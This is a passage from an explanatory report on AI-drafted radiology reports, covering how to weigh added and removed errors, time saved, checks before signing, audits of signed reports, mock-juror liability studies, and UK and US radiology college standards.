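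Setting the margin requires a judgement about patients that statistics alone can't supply. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* defines the margin as the largest clinically acceptable difference, which researchers should choose and justify before the study. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, explain that these trials suit treatments with advantages other than effectiveness. The advantage of AI drafts is that they save time, and a margin of one percentage point means accepting up to ten more reports with serious errors per 1,000 in return. A department that finds this unacceptable should choose a smaller margin, which will require a larger study.

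A blunt measure makes non-inferiority easier to show, because errors that reviewers overlook can't add to the difference.

### Counting the errors that drafts add and remove

A single error rate doesn't show how drafts change reports. They can add false findings and cause omissions while also pointing out abnormalities that radiologists would have missed. A department can combine these effects:

net change in errors = *F* × *f* + *O* × (*a* − *u*) − *H* × *k*

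*F* is the number of fabricated findings in the drafts, and *f* is the share that remain after review. *O* is the number of abnormalities the drafts omit. Radiologists miss a share *a* of these when they use the drafts and a share *u* when they read without them. *H* is the number of real findings that the drafts include but radiologists would have missed without the drafts, and *k* is the share of these that radiologists accept.

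Here is the calculation for 1,000 reports, with invented values.

| Effect of the drafts | Calculation | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated findings left in | 30 × 10% | +3 |
| Extra omissions | 80 × (30% − 20%) | +8 |
| Findings the drafts helped radiologists report | 40 × 60% | −24 |
| **Net change** | | **−13** |

The signed reports contain 13 fewer errors with drafts than without. But an auditor who compared them with the images would find 27 errors that were also in the drafts: 3 fabricated findings and 24 omissions. The radiologists would have made 16 of those omissions even without the drafts. The audit would not show the 24 other omissions that the drafts prevented.

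The result depends heavily on how many findings the drafts name that radiologists would have missed. If there were only 10 per 1,000 reports, the gain would be 6 and the signed reports would contain a net 5 more errors. The break-even point is 11 / 0.6, or about 18 such findings per 1,000 reports.

The break-even point can also be expressed as the share of radiologists' misses that the drafts name. Working alone, the radiologists in the example miss 16 findings that the drafts also omit, plus the *H* findings that the drafts name. To break even, the drafts have to name 18 of 34 missed findings, or a little over half. Harrison.ai reports a share of 63% for its own drafts. At that share, *H* would be about 27 and the drafts would remove about 5 errors overall.

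Omissions can also reverse the result. If the effect were as large as the 32 percentage points in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, the drafts in the original example would cause about 26 extra omissions instead of 8. Overall, there would be 5 more errors instead of 13 fewer. This is a pessimistic case because that experiment included unusually many AI errors.

The formula leaves out some effects that a department may want to add. Misplaced findings that radiologists miss during review increase the total. Drafts may also stop radiologists from reporting false findings of their own, as the software seems to have done in the brain tumour study.

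### Weighting errors by severity

The balance so far counts a missed cancer the same as a missed harmless cyst. Suppose the 13 fewer errors break down as follows.

| Effect of the drafts | Serious | Minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated findings left in | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Extra omissions | +3 | +5 | +8 |
| Findings the drafts helped radiologists report | −2 | −22 | −24 |
| **Net change** | **+2** | **−15** | **−13** |

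The drafts remove 15 minor errors but add 2 serious ones. If a serious error counts *w* times as much as a minor one, the weighted change in errors is 2*w* − 15, so the drafts do more harm than good if *w* is above 7.5. Most people would probably weight a missed cancer well above 7.5.

No experiment can determine how much weight to give errors. Clinicians should agree on the weighting before they see the results, and the department should publish the counts of serious and minor errors separately so that others can apply their own weights.

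### Setting hours beside errors

Northwestern's average saving of 29.4 seconds per X-ray amounts to about 8.2 hours per 1,000. But the paper's reported total of about 63 hours is only about two-thirds of the total expected from that average.

The gap could come from the statistical model that Huang and colleagues used for the average, if they calculated the 63 hours from the actual times. Such models often give each category equal weight, but 82% of these X-rays were of the chest. If drafts saved about 13 seconds on a chest X-ray and 46 on any other, the equally weighted average would be 29.4 seconds, but the total would be about 63 hours. This is only a guess, since the researchers found no clear evidence that the saving differed between chest X-rays and others. The 63-hour figure could also be a mistake. Until someone explains the gap, a cautious department should expect about 5.3 hours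 saved per 1,000 X-rays, not 8.2.

The department can then compare the two results. If there are 13 fewer errors and they are no more severe, drafts save time and help patients, so there is no tradeoff. If there are 5 more errors, the department saves 8.2 hours but patients are worse off.

The ratio of time saved to extra errors, 1.6 hours per error, is very imprecise and doesn't account for how serious the errors are. Northwestern's published margin of error alone puts the saving between 2.2 and 14 hours per 1,000 X-rays, or from about 26 minutes to almost 3 hours per extra error.

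Keeping the figures separate also makes it easier to see whether radiologists could use some of the saved time to prevent the extra errors. If they spent 12 seconds searching each X-ray before opening the draft, they would still save 4.8 of the 8.2 hours. The search would have to prevent 5 of the 8 extra omissions to bring the number of errors back to what it was without drafts. If the true saving is only 5.3 hours, the same search would reduce it to about 2 hours.

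## Checks before signing and audits afterwards

Drafts save time, and a department can use some of it to catch their errors. Most checks catch only some kinds of error. The table lists the checks in the order a department would use them. "No" in the last column means there seems to be no published test of that check.

| Safeguard | Errors it can catch | Time cost | Tested with drafts from images? |
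|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding drafts for some examinations | Every error the draft would have introduced | The whole saving on those examinations | No |
| Independent first look | Omissions, fabricated findings and some misplaced ones | About 12 s per X-ray, far longer for CT | No |
| Confirming each finding | Fabricated and misplaced findings | A few seconds per finding | In use, but without published survival rates |
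| Links from text to image | Fabricated and misplaced findings | Probably little | No, only heatmaps shown with AI ratings |
| Text check before signing | Contradictions and slips in wording | 6–25 s of computing per report, plus false alarms | No, only on radiologists' reports |
| AI second reading after signing | Omissions | About 3 s of a radiologist's time per alert | No, only on radiologists' reports |
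| Audit of signed reports | All types, but often after treatment has begun | About 30 hours per 300 X-rays | Partly, at Northwestern |

### Safeguards while the radiologist works

A department could withhold drafts for any examination type where they contain more errors than a normal template, as CT drafts did in 38 of the 41 tests described earlier. Doing so by examination type is probably safer than by the model's confidence in each draft, because radiologists who know that the software hides low-confidence drafts may check the remaining ones less carefully.

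The reporting software could enforce the images-first review described earlier by hiding the draft until the radiologist has dictated a few words about the image. A radiologist in a hurry could dictate "normal" every time, so the department would need to compare these notes with the signed reports occasionally.

Radiologists who use Mosaic's software already confirm, edit or reject each finding, so they have to decide on every fabricated or misplaced one, but a nodule that the draft omits isn't listed for them to check. Confirming 25 statements in a CT draft at three seconds each would take 75 seconds, a little over a fifth of the 5.7 minutes that drafts saved per CT report at Northwestern. Confirming only the abnormal findings would be faster, but a false "No pneumothorax" would then go unchecked. Radiologists may also fall into the habit of clicking "confirm" without looking.

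Links from each sentence to the image would make these checks quicker but, like heatmaps, could also make a wrong statement more convincing.

### What a text checker can find

A text checker is software, now usually a language model, that looks for mistakes in the wording of a report without access to the images. Like the human proofreaders in the earlier experiments, it usually can't catch a fabricated finding that appears in both the findings and the impression. If the radiologist deletes the finding from only one section, the checker can flag the contradiction, so the check is most useful after editing is finished.

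A text checker that also has access to the patient's sex and history can catch a few fabrications. For example, it could flag the hysterectomies that one CT model reported in patients with a prostate, or a comparison with an earlier scan that doesn't exist. But most fabricated findings are medically plausible, and a text checker can't catch those.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), which apply in the UK, encourage hospitals to hold back each report for up to about two minutes so that its author can correct typing errors before anyone else sees it. An automated check could run during that delay, although the college intends the delay only for correcting typing errors, and the radiologist may have moved on to the next patient by the time an alert appears.

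### How well text checkers perform

In one of the least encouraging tests, *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) made four copies of each of 256 reports from one hospital and planted one error in each copy. Two general-purpose models then had to decide whether each of the 1,024 copies contained an error and, if so, which of four kinds. GPT-4.1, the better of the two, detected the following shares of the errors.

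| Planted error | CT | MRI | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormality in the wrong place or on the wrong side | 81.7% | 49.0% | 79.2% |
| Physically impossible finding | 46.2% | 33.7% | 47.9% |
| Contradiction that affects the diagnosis | 88.5% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | 72.1% | 79.8% | 85.4% |

Overall, GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. On a stricter measure, which also required the model to name the right category, GPT-4.1 succeeded 48.2% of the time. The paper's conclusion that the models missed most of the important errors depends on this stricter measure. An alert with the wrong category would still help a radiologist, so 66.5% is the more relevant figure for a department.

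The test was harsh because the models had no examples to learn from and some of the impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain, would probably mislead nobody. But it was also lenient, because every report contained an error, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. This also means the test couldn't measure how many false alarms a radiologist would face.

False alarms are the main difficulty in ordinary work, because most reports are correct. If 1% of reports contain an error and a checker wrongly flags 10% of the rest, there will be about ten false alarms for every real error. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to reduce false alarms on 1,000 reports from a public collection recorded as error-free. A single prompt to a language model flagged 192 reports, of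 which about 12 had a real error. In a multi-step version, a small model removed everything except the findings and impression, then a larger model listed possible errors and re-examined each one. This version flagged 88 reports, of which about 14 had a real error.

The extra steps more than halved the reviewing work without dropping alerts for real errors, but five in six alerts were still false. Just over half of the false alerts came from statements that were worded differently but meant the same thing. A department with 500 reports a day would get 44 alerts, about seven of them useful.

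Peng's team in New York reduced false alarms by requiring two models to agree. In RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, GPT-4 and a version of Llama 3 trained on planted errors each checked 55,339 real chest X-ray reports for four kinds of error, including swapped sides and misplaced negatives. Both models flagged the same kind of error in 606 reports, or about 1.1%. Two radiologists judged 200 of these in the review described earlier. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163.

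At a minute per alert, someone could review all 606 in about ten hours, which is little time for 55,339 reports. But nobody knows how many errors the models missed, and requiring two models to agree must increase that number. The 99 out of 200 also only approximates the share of all alerts that were right, because the radiologists reviewed equal numbers of each kind of error, however common it was among the 606.

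The best results so far come from two hospitals in Yunnan, China. Wang and colleagues had two senior radiologists check all 95,582 reports from the first hospital for errors, without seeing the images or the output of the model being tested. They found an error in 4.6% of the reports, even though a senior radiologist had already routinely reviewed every one. Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, flagged 99% of the reports with an error, and 90% of its flags were correct, which is about 51 alerts per 1,000 reports, five of them false. On 44,839 reports from the second hospital, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.94.

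The higher error rate in Yunnan doesn't explain most of the difference from Kim's study, where 16% of alerts were useful. If errors in Yunnan had been as rare as in Kim's reports, about 70% of Qwen3's alerts would still have been right. How each study defined an error probably matters more. The Yunnan radiologists also counted wrong numbering, misspellings and stray words, which a language model can recognise with little medical judgement. Alerts about contradictions between findings and impression were right only 75% of the time.

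The 99% may also be too high. The study's three proofreaders missed or misclassified at least a third of the errors in their test, so the two radiologists who labelled 95,582 reports probably missed some too. Any error that the radiologists and Qwen3 both missed doesn't count against the model.

Wang and colleagues excluded errors that can be detected only by looking at the images. The high scores therefore don't measure how many fabricated findings or missed nodules such a checker would catch in AI drafts, and it would probably catch very few.

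*Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (Hartsock, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the burden for CT reports, which are longer. The checker ran on a cancer centre's own computers and took an average of 25 seconds per report. It flagged 90 of 638 dictated reports (14.1%), mostly for mismatches between or within sections. Two radiologists reviewed 45 reports and agreed that the checker had judged mismatches correctly in 37. Only four of the 45 were unflagged, too few to show how often the checker misses a mismatch. In one false alarm, it mistook a research coordinator's name for the patient's and flagged a mismatch between the patient's sex and the anatomy.

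A checker can also miss serious errors when it has the source documents. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) simulated AI systems that write summaries and follow-up records from a patient's documents. The systems made at least one serious error in 19.4% of attempts. When fixed rules and a second language model checked each entry against the documents before the system could save it, serious errors still occurred in 13.2% of attempts. About two-thirds of the entries that the safeguards blocked were harmless. The simulation didn't involve images, but it suggests that a department shouldn't expect an automatic check to remove most errors, even when the evidence is in writing.

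### Second readings of the image after signing

Software has to analyse the image to find a nodule that the report doesn't mention. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested a commercial product that does this after the radiologist has signed the report. One part detects abnormalities on the X-ray, another extracts the findings from the report, and the product raises an alert when the report omits an important abnormality. They ran it on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals.

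| Stage | X-rays remaining |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with a signed report | 25,104 |
| Software raised an alert | 5,289 (21.1%) |
| Vendor's radiologist judged that the report missed something relevant | 47 |
| Hospital's radiologist confirmed it | 35 (0.1% of all X-rays) |

The 35 confirmed misses were 25 nodules, six small pneumothoraces and four areas of consolidation. The software raised 151 alerts for each confirmed miss. The vendor's radiologist dismissed most alerts at a glance and reviewed all 5,289 in under five hours, at about three seconds each, or less than nine minutes per confirmed miss. At 30 seconds per alert, the review would have taken about 75 minutes per confirmed miss.

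Three seconds is too little time to judge reliably whether a faint shadow is a nodule, and the reviewer, a vendor employee, had no access to earlier images. The 0.1% is therefore probably well below the true rate of important misses. It also excludes anything the software overlooked. Topff and colleagues cite two earlier studies of X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal, in which AI helped to find relevant missed abnormalities in 2.4% and 11.3% of cases. Differences in the selection of X-rays and the definition of "relevant" must explain some of that gap. A department can't use any of these figures as its own miss rate.

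In a department with 500 chest X-rays a day, the product would raise about 105 alerts a day and find about seven confirmed misses every ten days. It runs in the background after the report is signed, so it doesn't interrupt the radiologist, but the patient's doctor may already have acted on the report. Running it before signature would avoid this, but radiologists would get an alert on about one in five X-rays and might soon dismiss them all.

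Nobody seems to have tried this kind of second reading on reports that began as AI drafts. It could work better on them than on dictated reports if radiologists are more likely to miss a finding when a draft omits it than when they dictate. It could also fail completely if the second reader is the drafting model or has similar training, because it would tend to overlook the same nodules. A department should therefore prefer a second reader from a different developer and test it on known omissions from the department's own drafts.

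The product finds abnormalities that the report omits, but it doesn't check whether reported abnormalities are on the image. Software could in principle flag every reported pneumothorax that it can't detect on the image, but this would raise false alarms whenever the radiologist had seen something that the software couldn't detect.

### An audit that follows each error

An audit measures how well these safeguards work together. It needs records that many reporting systems don't keep by default: the unedited draft, every later version, the signed report, the model version, and when the radiologist opened the images, saw the draft and signed. With these records, the department can monitor all its reports with little effort and examine a small sample thoroughly.

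For the sample, the department randomly selects 300 X-rays with AI-drafted reports each quarter. Two radiologists read the images without seeing the draft or the signed report, as they would for the initial estimate of draft errors. The department compares their agreed findings with the draft to identify errors, then checks whether each error remains in the signed report. Suppose the drafts contained 30 errors. The radiologists who signed the reports removed 24 completely, removed two from the findings but not the impression, and left four unchanged. The survival rate is 13% if the department counts only the four unchanged errors and 20% if it also counts the two left in the impression. It should count those two, because many doctors read only the impression. The audit should also list correct statements that the signing radiologists deleted and new errors that they introduced, because the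 survival rate includes neither.

With 30 errors and a survival rate of 12%, one quarter's result has a margin of about 12 percentage points either way. After a year, with about 120 errors, the margin would be about 6 points. The double readings would take 120 hours a year. A department that drafts reports for 500 X-rays on each of 250 working days would save between 660 and 1,025 hours at Northwestern's rates, so the audit would use 12% to 18% of the time saved.

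The sample is also much too small to judge individual radiologists. With ten radiologists, each would have signed about three of the quarter's 30 faulty drafts. The department can use the automatic records to decide whose reports to sample more heavily, as long as it doesn't treat those records as measures of quality.

| Measure | When to look more closely | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts signed unedited, by reader | One reader's share jumps, or everyone's does after a software update | Better drafts or more normal X-rays raise it, while changing one comma in an unread draft lowers it |
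| Time from opening to signing, by reader | Some times are too short for anyone to have looked at the images | A phone call lengthens it, and a fast reader may be a careful one |
| Addenda | Several correct the same kind of error | They record only errors that someone noticed, and many concern typing errors or templates |
| Blind review of a sample | Survival rises for one type of error | The reviewers may miss the same subtle findings as the radiologist who signed |

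The first two measures are more useful together. A reader who signs 80% of drafts unedited may just have a list of mostly normal outpatient X-rays. If the same reader also signs many of them within five seconds of opening the case, the department has good reason to review more of that reader's reports. But some radiologists who learn that the department tracks their times may leave cases open longer without reading them more carefully.

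Auditors will find errors that still matter to patients, so the sample should come from recent reports. The department also needs a rule for correcting a report and contacting the patient's doctor straight away. It can return to doubtful cases months later, when a CT scan may have shown who was right.

A survival rate doesn't show whether patients would have been better off without drafts. To find out, the department could withhold the draft for a random one in 20 X-rays and include some of these in the blind review. It would lose 5% of the time that drafts save, but it could fairly compare errors and reporting times with and without drafts. Radiologists would also stay in practice at reading without help. Detecting a difference of one percentage point in serious errors would still take thousands of reviewed reports, so hospitals would need to pool their results.

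The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, in which practices can monitor their imaging software, and is working on adding an automated assessment of drafting models. If that assessment treats signed reports as the correct answer, it will miss the errors that radiologists didn't correct before signing. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) gives departments step-by-step advice on monitoring. Its appendices include an example audit of software that detects pneumothorax and a discussion of what software or scanner updates can change.

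### How mock jurors judged a second look

A first look without AI may also protect the radiologist in court. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment published in 2026 in which 282 people read about an invented lawsuit. In the lawsuit, a 50-year-old came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms and had a brain CT scan. AI software correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

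Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan first without AI and then again with AI. In the first group, 106 of 142 (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care to the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second. The true difference could be from about 11 to 33 percentage points. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that practices have to weigh the protection of reading a scan twice against the extra time it takes.

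The radiologist in this story rejected correct AI advice, which is like deleting a true finding from a draft rather than signing a false one. An earlier experiment by the same group is closer to an omission in a draft. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), half of the participants sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist missed a brain bleed, but only a third did when told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. This gives departments another reason to measure their drafts' errors, although a real court might ask why a radiologist who knew the error rate didn't check more carefully.

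Neither experiment involved signing a draft with a fabricated or misplaced finding. The participants also read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case.

### What the radiology colleges require

The Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 standards require a named human author to review, verify and approve everything AI contributes to a report, and to take responsibility for the final version. Under the standards, the report should also clearly identify AI-generated content, and employers must train staff to use the software. Digital Health News' *AI underused where it could deliver productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 11% of UK radiology departments use AI to draft reports, though this figure may include software that works from dictation.

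The standards rule out using AI-generated formats to imply "a degree of scrutiny that has not taken place", which is especially important for anyone who introduces drafts. An AI draft of a CT report may contain a normal sentence for every organ, including organs that a radiologist wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. Under this rule, the radiologist has to check each organ or delete the sentence about it. Deleting is quicker, and the report then more accurately reflects what the radiologist looked at.

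AI content is hard to label once a radiologist has edited half of a draft. A single line at the bottom ("prepared with AI assistance") doesn't show which sentences came from the software, and marking every sentence would make the report hard to read. A short label in the report, together with a full record of its versions, would probably meet the purpose of the rule, since an investigator could then work out who wrote what.

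The Council of the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026. The resolution text of the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers generative AI. Under it, the user should be a licensed physician who could do the same work without the software and can judge whether its output is valid. Practices should also have a group that oversees AI and document how physicians will review its output and whether the medical record will show it. The college presents the parameter as educational guidance, not a legal standard of care.

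Under the American definition, a first-year resident can't verify an AI-drafted CT report, because first-year residents can't yet report CT scans independently. A department that lets residents edit drafts therefore still needs a qualified radiologist to review the images as well as the resident's text.
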